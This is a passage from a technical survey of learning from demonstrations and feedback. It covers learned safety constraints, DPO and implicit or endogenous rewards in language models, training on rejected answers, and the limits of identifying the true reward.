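The learned constraint may also differ from the rule the experts meant to follow. *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube* (Qadri, Swamy et al., 2025) proves that under ideal conditions the method recovers all states from which failure is inevitable, not just the failures themselves. For example, a car at 20 metres per second that brakes at 8 metres per second squared needs 25 metres to stop. Experts who never hit a wall also never drive towards one at that speed from less than 25 metres away, so their demonstrations fit both "don't hit the wall" and "don't get too close to stop".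 A truck with half the braking power needs 50 metres, so a constraint learned from trucks would make cars too cautious.

In Qadri and colleagues' simulations, the less agile of two vehicles also produced the larger forbidden region. A learned constraint may therefore need relearning when the vehicle changes, which limits the advantage of constraints in the shortcut example. A cost learned from crash logs probably has the same limitation, since it also marks the last moments before a crash. OSIL may then count the danger twice, because its Q-function adds future costs to a cost that already reflects them.

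### SafeQIL: caution without a constraint

Papadopoulos and Vouros (2026), in *Learning to Maintain Safety Through Expert Demonstrations in Settings with Unknown Constraints*, use safe demonstrations and an observed task reward but do not try to identify a constraint. Their method, SafeQIL, trains a classifier $\phi(s)$ to estimate whether a state belongs to the demonstrations. In familiar states the agent learns from the task reward. In unfamiliar ones it gets the penalty $\log\phi(s)$, and the method also discourages Q-values above an estimate taken from the closest demonstrated state. (The published formula selects the state with the lowest cosine similarity, which is the least similar one, presumably by a slip.)

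| Method | Recorded behaviour | Task reward | Practice in the environment |
|---|---|---|---|
| SafeMIL | Bad and unlabelled | None | No |
| OSIL | Bad and unlabelled, with high returns | None | No |
| Inverse constraint learning | Safe | Known | Usually |
| SafeQIL | Safe | Observed | Yes |

On four simulated tasks with 40 human demonstrations each, SafeQIL reduced safety costs by 30% to 92% compared with an agent that ignored safety, but it often sacrificed much of its task performance to do so. On a button-pressing task, its average reward was −3.8, while the human demonstrator scored 14.1 with zero cost. In an ablation on Point-Goal1, removing the limit on Q-values lowered the average cost from 34 to 29 but made it vary much more between runs.

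SafeQIL treats unfamiliar states as dangerous, so it penalises even a safe manoeuvre if nobody demonstrated it. Crash logs would be more direct evidence of what to avoid.

### Whether a cost is a reward

SafeMIL and OSIL arguably still learn without an explicit reward function, because the cost doesn't specify a goal and both methods learn the goal by imitation. The field also uses the phrase loosely. For example, *Discriminative Barrier Functions for Safe Adversarial Imitation Learning from Observation* (2026) describes SafeDICE as "without explicit reward learning", despite its preference-based reward.

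The opposing view is that a negated cost is a reward. SafeMIL trains its cost as a preference-based method would train a reward, and OSIL's cost Q-function is an ordinary action value with the sign reversed. Burnwal and colleagues themselves compare OSIL's loss to TD3+BC, an offline reinforcement learning method that combines cloning with a reward Q-function. On this view, both methods learn an explicit safety reward, though not a task reward.

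OSIL and SafeMIL fail differently when the learned cost is wrong. OSIL optimises its policy against the cost, so the policy can exploit errors, for example by choosing an unrecorded action whose predicted cost is too low. SafeMIL uses the cost only to reweight recorded driving, so an error in the cost makes it copy the wrong drivers.

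## Language models: rejected answers and implicit rewards

Companies that run chatbots have the same data problem as the car manufacturer. They store millions of conversations, but users report only a few replies as toxic or wrong, and nobody scores the rest. Most work on this problem compares pairs of answers, but some methods use only rejected answers, and others reportedly need no labels.

### Text as a decision process

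A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The network gives every token in its vocabulary a score, called a logit, and a softmax turns the logits into probabilities. In decision-process terms, the state is the prompt plus everything written so far, the action is the next token, and a trajectory is a complete answer. The reward is the only part of the decision process that is missing. The transitions are deterministic and known because choosing a token just appends it to the text, as *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025) points out.

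Text is easier than driving in one respect because each action has a single possible outcome, which avoids the bias that random outcomes cause in IQ-Learn and SafeDICE. Answers also have finite length, so most papers set $\gamma = 1$.

### Direct preference optimisation

The older way to train a chatbot from comparisons has two stages. Developers fit a reward model to people's choices with the Bradley–Terry loss, then use reinforcement learning to raise the reward while keeping the policy close to a reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, usually the model they started from. For a prompt $x$ and an answer $y$, the second stage solves

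$$\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[r(x,y)] - \beta\, D_{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big).$$

The Lagrangian argument behind the softmax policy gives the solution

$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)},$$

where $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities sum to one. Solving for the reward yields

$$r(x,y) = \beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)} + \beta\log Z(x).$$

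Nobody can compute $Z(x)$, which is a sum over every possible answer. But the Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards, and two answers to the same prompt share the same $Z(x)$. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), published in 2023, therefore trains the policy directly on the comparisons:

$$\min_\pi\; -\mathbb{E}\left[\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y^+\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+\mid x)} - \beta\log\frac{\pi(y^-\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^-\mid x)}\right)\right].$$

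With $\beta = 0.1$, a predicted preference of 73% requires the odds between the two answers to shift by a factor of $e^{10}$, or about 22,000. Over 100 tokens, changing the probability of each token by about 10% is enough to produce this shift.

The loss depends only on the difference between the two log-ratios, so it can fall while both answers become less likely. *From r to Q* (Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues, 2024) explains why this often happens. Averaged over the reference model's answers, the log-ratio $\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ equals $-D_{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}}\,\|\,\pi)$, which is negative whenever the two models differ. Developers often train the reference model on the preferred answers first, so those answers then lose probability on average. That probability goes to answers that appear in no comparison, so the data contain no evidence of their quality.

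### Logits as Q-values

DPO treats a whole answer as one action. Rafailov and colleagues derived the same loss token by token. With a penalty for leaving the reference model, the soft Bellman equation becomes

$$Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + \beta\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(a\mid s) + V(s'),$$

and the optimal policy satisfies $\beta\log\pi(a\mid s) = Q(s,a)-V(s)$. Combining the two gives

$$\beta\log\frac{\pi(a\mid s)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a\mid s)} = r(s,a) + V(s') - V(s).$$

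The soft values cancel when summed over an answer, except for the value of the prompt, which both answers share. The total is the quantity in the DPO loss. A model trained on judgements of whole answers therefore also gives each token a score equal to the token's reward up to potential shaping.

Under this interpretation, the logits of any language model are the optimal soft Q-values for some reward. This is a weak claim because it holds even for a network with random weights. The logits also do not uniquely determine the reward of each token, for the same reason as in IQ-Learn.

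The 2024 experiments used a model with 2.8 billion parameters that summarised Reddit posts. In one example, Rafailov and colleagues changed a job offer in a summary from \$38,000 to \$250,000 and the position from entry-level to management. The token scores dropped at both errors and stayed similar elsewhere. Keeping the five most probable partial summaries at each step, instead of one, raised the win rate against human-preferred summaries by 10–15%. Keeping more than five produced much longer summaries and lower win rates, a sign that the search had begun to exploit errors in the implicit reward.

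Implicit rewards also appear to depend too much on wording. In *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) trained implicit and explicit reward models from the same language models with the same data and loss. The explicit models computed the reward with an extra layer on the network's internal representation of the answer. They performed better when the researchers paraphrased or translated the answers, while the implicit models did as well or better when the subject changed to maths or code. Raising an answer's implicit reward means raising the probability of its particular tokens, which does not necessarily raise the reward of another answer with the same meaning.

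Razin and colleagues also tested a rival explanation, that an implicit reward model has a harder task because it must learn to produce good answers as well as recognise them. The models in the test had to recognise Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes that visit every point of a network once and return to the start. The implicit model ranked 99.3% of test pairs correctly, compared with 98.0% for the explicit model, but the implicit model could not produce any correct routes.

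### A reward from next-token prediction

DPO needs comparisons. Li, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Generalist Reward Models*, claim that any model trained to predict the next token already contains a usable reward, which they call endogenous. Next-token prediction is behavioural cloning of text, and IQ-Learn without its regulariser is also cloning, so the trained logits solve the unregularised IQ-Learn problem. Applying the inverse soft Bellman operator to them gives, at temperature 1,

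$$\hat r(s,a) = \log\hat\pi(a\mid s) + \hat V(s) - \hat V(s').$$

Li and colleagues tested this reward on RM-Bench, a benchmark in which a reward model must pick the better of two answers. The methods in the first two rows of the table use the same language model, and those in the last two are reward models trained on preference data.

| Reward | Easy | Normal | Hard | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
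| Endogenous | 86.9 | 74.4 | 49.4 | 70.2 |
| Asking the model whether the answer is correct | 70.7 | 65.3 | 57.8 | 64.6 |
| Skywork-Reward 8B | 89.0 | 74.7 | 46.6 | 70.1 |
| Nemotron-340B-Reward | 81.0 | 71.4 | 56.1 | 69.5 |

Li and colleagues conclude that the endogenous reward can surpass trained reward models, but it led by 0.1 points and scored slightly below chance on the hard pairs. The language model was Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which its developers had already tuned to follow instructions and match human preferences, so the benchmark result doesn't show what next-token prediction achieves alone.

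Instructions in the prompt change the reward considerably. The reward matched 77% of the choices in an academic test set when the prompt described academic preferences, but only 30% when the prompt was about entertainment. In a separate experiment, Li and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B by reinforcement learning on its own endogenous reward, and its average score on five maths benchmarks rose from 33.0 to 38.8.

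### The objection: a log-probability under another name

Adding up the endogenous reward over a complete answer makes the soft values cancel again:

$$\sum_t \hat r(s_t,a_t) = \log\hat\pi(y\mid x) + \hat V(x).$$

The last term depends only on the prompt, so ranking two answers to the same prompt by endogenous reward is the same as ranking them by how likely the model is to write them. Li and colleagues derive this formula and regard it as reasonable, since answers that are common in the training data should get a high reward. This holds if near-optimal experts wrote the data, an assumption that *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) states explicitly. It is a strong assumption for text from the open internet. In the driving archive, the corresponding reward would favour whatever most customers do at an amber light, whether or not it is good driving.

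The formula also shows where any improvement must come from. If training includes an entropy bonus at the same temperature, the optimal policy for $\hat r$ is the original model, because its logits already satisfy the soft Bellman equation. Without the bonus, the optimum is to write the single most probable answer every time. A penalty of strength $\lambda$ for leaving the original model gives a policy in between,

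$$\pi(y\mid x) \propto \hat\pi(y\mid x)^{1+1/\lambda}.$$

If the model gives one answer 60% of the time and another 40%, a penalty of $\lambda = 0.1$ changes these probabilities to 99% and 1%. Li and colleagues used $\lambda = 0.01$.

They also prove that training on the endogenous reward reduces how far the model can fall short of the expert. The shortfall can grow with the square of the answer's length under cloning, but only in proportion to the length after this training. The theorem assumes that the expert chooses answers with probabilities that rise exponentially with their true reward. Under that assumption, the expert's most common answer is the best one, so making the model more decisive improves it. They add that a second round of training would achieve nothing, and warn that training could amplify the model's biases.

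*Beyond Imitation* tested the raw log-probability as a reward on four models. Every token has a negative log-probability, so longer answers get lower totals and the policy learns to stop early. On Arena-Hard, a set of difficult prompts, a version of Llama-3.1-8B trained with this reward won 46% of comparisons with the fine-tuned model it started from. Subtracting the log-probability under a checkpoint from halfway through fine-tuning, which rewards what the model learned in the second half rather than what was already common, raised the win rate to 62.5%. Adding the soft values back to the reward lowered it to 59.3%.

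Wang, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Triviality Corrected Endogenous Reward*, apply the objection to creative writing, where the most probable sentence is rarely the best. They asked three other language models to pick out exceptionally good sentences. On average, the log-probability reward was slightly lower for those sentences than for ordinary ones (−1.11 against −1.08). Their correction adds a bonus for tokens that fine-tuning on good writing made more likely, and shrinks the bonus for tokens that are already nearly certain.

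| Test | Fine-tuned model | With log-probability reward | With corrected reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long-form writing | 83.1 | 84.5 | 86.3 |
| Literature and arts | 63.1 | 64.6 | 67.8 |
| Maths, Qwen2.5-7B-Math | 44.1 | 48.9 | 50.2 |
| Maths, Llama-3.1-8B | 30.9 | 31.9 | 33.6 |

The uncorrected reward helped on every row, so restating a log-probability can help. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) examines how long such gains last. It studies rewards that a model computes from its own outputs during training, whereas Li and colleagues kept the scoring model fixed. Accuracy rose at first, sometimes as fast as in training with correct answers, then fell while the reward kept rising. Even with the most stable settings, accuracy collapsed after about 1,000 steps. Rewarding the probability of the whole answer led to very short answers, and rewarding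 the average log-probability per token led to repetition.

He and colleagues also trained a model separately on each of 25 maths problems. In 22 cases, training only made the model more confident in the answer it already preferred, right or wrong. In the other three, the preferred answer changed, twice from wrong to right. These rewards work where a model is more confident in correct answers than in wrong ones, which varies from problem to problem.

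In *LC-ERD*, Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026) call the same weakness "mimetic bias" and report gains of 8.5% to 14.2% in reasoning accuracy over standard endogenous rewards. Their correction to the reward has the form of potential shaping, so in theory it doesn't change the biased reward's optimal policy. The gains more likely come from another part of the method, which pulls the model toward solutions whose final answers passed a check, and that check is a source of labels.

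*Policy Improvement-Guided Replay for Continual Reinforcement Learning* (November 2026) measures how the endogenous reward changes over training. Apart from a term that depends only on the prompt, this change is the log-ratio of the policies at the start and end of training, the same quantity that DPO uses.

### Training on rejected answers alone

Suppose the chatbot company has only the reported replies. The obvious objective to minimise is $\log\pi(y^-\mid x)$, but it has no minimum, as in the control tasks where Hoang and colleagues tried it. Minimising it is often called gradient ascent because it raises the usual training loss.

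The derivative of $\log\pi(a\mid s)$ with respect to the logit of token $a$ is $1-\pi(a\mid s)$, which approaches 1 as the token becomes rare. Training therefore pushes down about as hard on a rejected token with a probability of one in a billion as on one with a probability of 1%. The same weights produce all the model's other text, so continued pushing eventually ruins that text too, a failure researchers call catastrophic collapse.

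The derivative of the rejected token's log-probability with respect to the logit of any other token $b$ is $-\pi(b\mid s)$, so training against the rejected token raises each alternative's logit in proportion to its current probability. If a chatbot's usual alternative to an insult is an evasive reply, training it only on insults as rejected answers makes it more evasive.

*Negative Preference Optimization* (2024) starts from the DPO loss and deletes the preferred answer. The result, NPO, is

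$$\min_\pi\; \frac{2}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log\left(1+\left(\frac{\pi(y^-\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^-\mid x)}\right)^{\beta}\right)\right].$$

This loss can't fall below zero. Writing $\rho$ for the ratio inside it, the push on $\log\pi(y^-\mid x)$ is $2\rho^\beta/(1+\rho^\beta)$, where gradient ascent has a constant 1:

| Probability relative to the reference | Gradient ascent | NPO, $\beta=1$ | NPO, $\beta=0.1$ |
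|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1/10 | 1 | 0.18 | 0.89 |
| 1/1,000 | 1 | 0.002 | 0.67 |
| $10^{-30}$ | 1 | about 0 | 0.002 |

The last row is less extreme than it looks, since a 100-token answer reaches that point when each token becomes half as likely. *Modality-Aware Neuron Pruning for Unlearning in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2025) notes that NPO reduces to gradient ascent as $\beta$ approaches zero, and uses $\beta = 0.9$.

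The bound slows the collapse, but the loss still has no minimum and falls whenever a rejected answer becomes less likely. The answer's log-probability now drops roughly with the logarithm of training time instead of in proportion to it. NPO's main use has been unlearning, where developers want a model to forget particular text and it matters little what the model writes instead. *Extracting Forgotten Prompts from Targeted Unlearned Models* (2026) lists not having to specify a replacement as a feature, but this is a drawback for a chatbot that should give good answers.

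In *Negating Negatives* (2024), Duan and colleagues present distributional dispreference optimisation, which compares each rejected answer with the average over several answers that the model generated itself, in place of a preferred answer. The loss favours keeping the generated answers likely while making the rejected answer less likely. This closely resembles pairing crash logs with the unlabelled archive and has the same weakness. If some of the generated answers are also toxic, the loss favours keeping those likely too.

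Abdolmaleki and colleagues, in *Learning from negative feedback, or positive feedback or both* (2024), handle accepted and rejected answers in separate terms, so that a learner can use either kind alone. The work appeared at the ICLR conference in 2025. With rejected answers only, their approach amounts to

$$\min_\pi\; \mathbb{E}_{p_N}[\log\pi(y\mid x)] + \beta\, D_{KL}\big(\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi(\cdot\mid x)\big),$$

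where $p_N$ is the distribution of rejected answers. Writing out the divergence turns this, up to a constant, into

$$\min_\pi\; -\sum_y\big(\beta\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x) - p_N(y\mid x)\big)\log\pi(y\mid x).$$

If the bracket is never negative and $\beta$ is above 1, the solution is

$$\pi = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}} - p_N/\beta}{1-1/\beta}.$$

This is SafeDICE's subtraction formula, with the reference model in place of the archive and $1/\beta$ in place of the bad share. Suppose the reference model gives helpful, evasive and toxic replies with frequencies of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.3, and the frequencies among the rejected replies are 0.1, 0 and 0.9. With $\beta = 3$, the learned policy's frequencies are 0.7, 0.3 and 0. With $\beta = 6$, 18% of its replies are still toxic. With $\beta = 2$, the bracket for toxic replies is negative and the loss again falls without limit.

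A reference model therefore prevents collapse only if the penalty is strong enough, and the right strength depends on how much of the model's output is bad. The chatbot company can estimate this proportion by sampling replies and having people read them. Sampling a chatbot's replies in a laboratory is easy and safe, unlike sampling a car's driving on a public road.

### Penalising wrong answers in reasoning tasks

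In maths, a program can compare a model's final answer with the correct one. *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning* (2025) used this check to train models only by penalising their wrong answers. The models improved whether they had one attempt at each problem or up to 256, and they often matched or beat models trained with standard reinforcement learning. Reinforcing only right answers improved the models' performance with one attempt but made their solutions less varied, which lowered their performance with many attempts.

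This looks like strong support for learning from bad examples, but the setting differs from the crash logs in two ways. The checker labels every answer, so it also identifies the right ones, even though the training discards them. And the wrong answers come from the current model, not from a fixed collection. Averaged over the model's own answers, the penalty is simply the probability of being wrong, which can't fall below zero. Since

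$$\Pr(\text{wrong}) = 1 - \Pr(\text{right}),$$

lowering one is the same as raising the other. With unlimited samples, penalising wrong answers and rewarding right ones would produce identical updates. The differences in the experiments must come from finite batches and the details of the updates. For example, a batch with no right answers still provides a training signal if wrong answers count, but none if only right ones do.

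Later work examines which wrong answers are most useful. *Not All Negative Samples Are Equal* (2026) trains a separate model to produce wrong answers with plausible reasoning, then uses them as negative examples. It cites a 2025 finding by Hamdan and Yuret that models learn much more from near misses than from random errors. It also cites a 2026 finding by Tian and colleagues that training directly on wrong reasoning can improve performance on unfamiliar kinds of problems. One possible explanation is that wrong solutions often contain many correct steps.

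## Whether the recovered reward is the true one

Many of these methods produce a reward as well as a policy, and their papers often call it the recovered reward. For IQ-Learn, the evidence was a correlation of up to 0.99 with the simulators' real rewards. But identification theory, which studies what could be learned even from unlimited data, shows that behaviour in one environment only narrows the reward to a class. Different rewards in that class can imply different behaviour by the same agent in other environments.

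### What behaviour determines

A softmax policy reveals how far apart the Q-values in a state are, but not their level, the soft value $V(s)$. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, turn this into an exact description of the class. Take a policy that gives every action a positive probability, and choose any function $v$ of the state. Exactly one reward has that policy as its soft-optimal policy and $v$ as its soft value:

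$$r(s,a) = \log\pi(a\mid s) + v(s) - \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{s'}[v(s')].$$

Counting unknowns gives the same result. With $n$ states and $k$ actions, there are $nk$ unknown rewards. The probabilities in each state sum to one, so the policy supplies only $n(k-1)$ independent numbers. This leaves $n$ degrees of freedom in the reward undetermined.

Any two rewards in the class differ by potential shaping,

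$$\tilde r(s,a) = r(s,a) + \Phi(s) - \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{s'}[\Phi(s')],$$

where the potential $\Phi$ can be any bounded function of the state that is zero once an episode has ended. Shaping raises every Q-value in a state by $\Phi(s)$, which leaves the choices there unchanged. Van der Laan, Bibaut and Kallus (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, also state the converse: every reward that induces the same policy has this form. Kang traces the result to work by the econometricians Magnac and Thesmar in 2002.

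In the two-state example, where only action $a$ in $s_0$ leads to $s_1$, adding 1 to both Q-values in $s_1$ amounts to shaping with $\Phi(s_1) = 1$. It lowers the implied reward of $a$ from 0.82 to −0.08 and raises the rewards in $s_1$ from 1 and 0 to 2 and 1.

This ambiguity remains even under ideal conditions. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds that rewards can take any value on state-action pairs that the expert never reaches. Van der Laan and colleagues note that the scale of the reward is also undetermined, since doubling both a driver's rewards and entropy bonus leaves the driver's behaviour unchanged. They treat the discount factor as known, because inferring it from choices requires further assumptions. Assuming the wrong discount factor can make a learner rank actions incorrectly. If the demonstrator in the example has a discount factor of 0.5, a reward of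 1.34 for $a$ produces the recorded choices. A learner that assumes 0.9 will infer 0.82, even if it knows the other three rewards, and will wrongly rank $a$ below $b$.

### When the difference matters

Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, argue that ambiguity about the reward is harmless if every reward that fits the data leads to the same result in the intended use. Let $f(r)$ be the data that a reward $r$ produces, and $g(r)$ what one wants to compute from $r$. The data are sufficient if $f(r_1) = f(r_2)$ always implies $g(r_1) = g(r_2)$.

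Comparing policies in the original environment passes this test. In the example, taking $a$ and then the first action in $s_1$ has a discounted return of 1.72 under both rewards (0.82 + 0.9 × 1 and −0.08 + 0.9 × 2). *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) proves that the difference in value between any two policies is the same for every reward in the class. The simplest member, $\log\pi(a\mid s)$, is therefore enough to compare them, and van der Laan and colleagues use it to construct confidence intervals for these differences. If the manufacturer only wants to rank policies on the roads where it collected its logs, it doesn't need to know which reward is true, provided the drivers were soft-optimal for the reward it cares about.

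Predicting behaviour in a changed environment fails the test. Suppose roadworks make $b$ lead to $s_1$ as well. Both actions now have the same continuation, so the choice in $s_0$ depends only on their immediate rewards. Under the original reward, $b$ earns 1 − 0.82 = 0.18 more than the other action and is chosen with probability 0.55. Under the shaped reward, it earns 1.08 more and is chosen with probability 0.75. No amount of data from the old road layout would show which prediction is right.

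This is consistent with the 1999 theorem by Andrew Ng and colleagues that potential shaping preserves optimal policies in every environment, because their shaping term depends on the state that the agent actually reaches. Once $b$ leads to $s_1$, the term would lower the reward of $b$ from 1 to 0.1, and the probability would return to 0.55. A learner that stores one number for each state-action pair has already averaged over the old transitions, so it cannot make this adjustment.

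Averaging causes a second problem when outcomes are random. Suppose pulling out at a junction leads to a collision 1% of the time. A reward of −100 for a collision and 0 otherwise has the same average as a reward of −1 for pulling out, regardless of the outcome. Skalse and colleagues call changing one into the other S′-redistribution. If better brakes halve the risk, the average of the first reward improves to −0.5, while the second stays at −1. This is a problem for safety, where a reward is often meant to specify how bad a rare outcome is.

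### Choosing one reward from the class

Every method that outputs a single reward has a rule for choosing it. All the rewards in the table below exactly reproduce the recorded choices in the two-state example. The last column gives the probability of $b$ in $s_0$ after the roadworks.

| Rule | $s_0$, $a$ | $s_0$, $b$ | $s_1$, first | $s_1$, second | $b$ after the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
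| $b$ earns 1, second action earns 0 | 0.82 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 55% |
| $b$ earns 1, second action earns 1 | −0.08 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 75% |
| Rewards average zero in each state | 0.13 | −0.13 | 0.50 | −0.50 | 43% |
| Smallest average squared reward | 0.10 | −0.28 | 0.37 | −0.63 | 41% |
| Log-probability of the action | −0.31 | −1.31 | −0.31 | −1.31 | 27% |

The rules differ even on which of $a$ and $b$ has the higher reward. The predicted change in the bottom row is always zero, because with $\log\pi$ as the reward, every state has a soft value of zero, so where an action leads makes no difference.

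A very light squared penalty in IQ-Learn selects the fourth row. Kang attributes this selection to the penalty rather than to identification of the true reward. More demonstrations would bring the learner closer to that row even if another row were true. *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2025) states a similar limit, that its error bounds concern a least-squares representative of the class.

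**Anchor actions.** The first two rows use anchors, as GLADIUS does. If the anchor $a_s$ has the known reward $r_A(s)$, the soft value solves

$$V(s) = r_A(s) - \log\pi(a_s\mid s) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}\big[V(s')\mid s,a_s\big],$$

which has a single solution, and all other rewards follow. In the economist John Rust's 1987 study of bus maintenance, the anchor was replacing the engine, which has a known cost. Kang calls the anchor a normalisation that does not restrict which preferences the model can represent. That is correct for the original environment, but after the roadworks the choice between an anchor reward of 0 and one of 1 moves the prediction from 55% to 75%. An anchor is then a factual claim, and it can be wrong.

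*Just Classification and a Few Regressions* generalises the anchor. Its method, GenPQR, needs only the average reward in each state, $g(s) = \sum_a \mu(a\mid s)\,r(s,a)$, for some chosen action frequencies $\mu$. A classifier first estimates $\log\pi$. Regression then estimates the Q-function of the policy $\mu$ for the reward $\log\pi - g$, and the recovered reward is

$$r(s,a) = Q(s,a) - \sum_{a'}\mu(a'\mid s)\,Q(s,a') + g(s).$$

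With equal frequencies and $g = 0$, this gives the third row of the table.

The experiments compare GenPQR with DeepPQR, an earlier method that relies on a fixed anchor, in a simulation where the anchor's true reward is zero. With 200 trajectories and a rare anchor action, GenPQR's mean squared error was 0.91 and DeepPQR's was 2.60. With 2,500 trajectories and a common anchor, GenPQR's error was 0.60 and DeepPQR's was 0.70. With 40 possible actions, DeepPQR's error rose above 4 while GenPQR's stayed below 0.5, because GenPQR learns from transitions of every action.

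Another test estimated $g$ from a second dataset, which recorded states and noisy rewards but not actions. With 5,000 trajectories the error was 0.21, compared with 0.44 for GenPQR with the anchor. The manufacturer might do something similar with passenger comfort ratings for each kind of junction, even if nobody recorded what the driver did there. All these tests supplied a correct normalisation, so they measure how well the methods estimate a reward once somebody has decided which one to look for.

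**Absorbing states.** An absorbing state is one that the agent never leaves, such as the end of a game, and its reward is usually zero by definition. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Loop-Free Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Sequential Value Recovery with Q-Score Matching*, use this as a constraint when recovering the reward. Their method, LFIRL, starts with a diffusion policy, a network that generates an action by gradually removing noise from a random one. The network gives the slope of $\log\pi$ with respect to the action, which equals the slope of the soft Q-function (with uniform reference actions and a temperature of 1). This slope determines the soft Q-function only up to an unknown offset in each state. LFIRL trains another network to choose the offsets so that absorbing states have value zero and squared rewards elsewhere are small, then computes the reward.

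Absorbing states alone would not be enough, since every row of the table gives the end of the episode a value of zero. The penalty, which closely resembles IQ-Learn's, supplies what is missing.

Chen and colleagues compared recovered and true rewards step by step on six simulated tasks, including mazes and a robot kitchen. The average correlation between the two was 0.77 for LFIRL and 0.53 for IQ-Learn. On the kitchen task, the figures were 0.67 and 0.34. Removing the offsets made LFIRL worse on every task they tested. LFIRL trained two to three times faster than the fastest competing method in most settings.

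These correlations are hard to interpret. The rewards in the first two rows of the table produce identical behaviour, but their correlation over the four state-action pairs is 0.14. A reward with a low correlation may therefore still train a good policy, and a high correlation mainly shows that the method's rule for choosing offsets suited the benchmark. On the mazes and the kitchen, Chen and colleagues also trained new policies on the recovered rewards and ran them in the original environment. That test cannot distinguish between shaped versions of a reward, because they all have the same optimal policies in that environment.

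**Several environments or discount factors.** Cao and colleagues show that demonstrations for the same reward under two discount factors, or in sufficiently different environments, can determine that reward up to a constant. In the example, if the same drivers choose $b$ 55% of the time after the roadworks, the reward of $b$ must exceed that of $a$ by 0.18, and their earlier choices then give a soft value of 1.31 for $s_1$. Changing the discount factor to 0.5 in the original environment would also distinguish the first two rows, since drivers would choose $a$ 62% of the time under one and 52% under the other.

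Neither observation reveals the general level of the rewards in $s_0$, because no action leads there. The environments have to differ in the right places. The manufacturer has logs from different roads, but the method assumes that drivers want the same things on all of them and have adapted to each road. Data from the same drivers under two discount factors would be much harder to find.

**Restricting the reward.** Adversarial inverse reinforcement learning, a relative of GAIL, assumes that the reward depends only on the state. Kang proves that, under this assumption, the method recovers the reward up to a constant if transitions are deterministic, the states are sufficiently connected and training reaches its exact optimum. Recorded behaviour can be inconsistent with this assumption. In the example, both actions in $s_1$ end the episode, so a state-only reward would make them equally common,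 but the demonstrator chooses them 73% and 27% of the time.

Bayesian methods start with a prior, which assigns a probability to every reward, and return an updated distribution instead of a single reward. The data cannot change the relative probability of two rewards that predict the same behaviour. If the four rewards in the example have independent standard normal priors, the first row is 5.3 times as likely as the second, however many demonstrations there are.

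In *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues (2026) make this approach practical for larger problems. Their method, QVIRL, learns a Gaussian distribution over Q-values and uses the Bellman equation to convert it into a distribution over rewards. They tested it on 100 random grid worlds of 64 cells, with five demonstrations of five steps in each world. QVIRL's 90% intervals contained the true reward in 90% of cells, compared with 52% for AVRIL, an earlier method. On a scale where a random policy scores 0 and the best possible policy scores 100, policies trained on the average inferred reward scored 71 with QVIRL, −22 with AVRIL and 75 with slow but nearly exact sampling.

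The true rewards in these worlds were Gaussian, which suits a Gaussian prior. The intervals would be less trustworthy for a person whose preferences are very unlikely under the prior.

QVIRL also worked on Atari games from screen images, scoring 19.7 on Pong and 701 on Space Invaders, where IQ-Learn scored 20.0 and 740. The distribution is more useful for choosing which demonstrations to request. In Lunar Lander, Bajgar and colleagues let QVIRL choose the starting states for new demonstrations, and it learned much faster than with random ones. New starting states help with situations the expert had not reached, but they don't resolve the ambiguity from potential shaping, because the transitions stay the same.

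### Goals and irrationality

All these repairs assume that the demonstrator is soft-optimal. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) drop this assumption in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. For example, a driver who speeds through a village may enjoy speed, or may dislike speeding but have misread the limit.

They split an agent into a reward and a planner, the rule that turns a reward into behaviour. Only the behaviour is visible, and many pairs produce it. At least three require almost no thought:

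- a perfectly rational planner, with a reward for doing exactly what the agent does;
- a planner that always does the worst thing possible, with the negative of that reward;
- a planner that ignores its reward, with a reward of zero.

Armstrong and Mindermann show that preferring the simplest explanation does not identify the true reward. Given the agent's behaviour, each of these three pairs takes only a few extra words to describe, so all three are about as simple as any explanation can be. The true explanation of a person has to specify their actual values and biases, and is probably longer. They conclude that inferring preferences requires normative assumptions, meaning assumptions about what counts as a mistake, and that these cannot be derived from behaviour alone.

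Observing more environments doesn't answer this argument, because a planner that maximises $r$ and one that minimises $-r$ behave identically in all of them. The identification results of Cao and colleagues apply only once somebody has chosen the planner.

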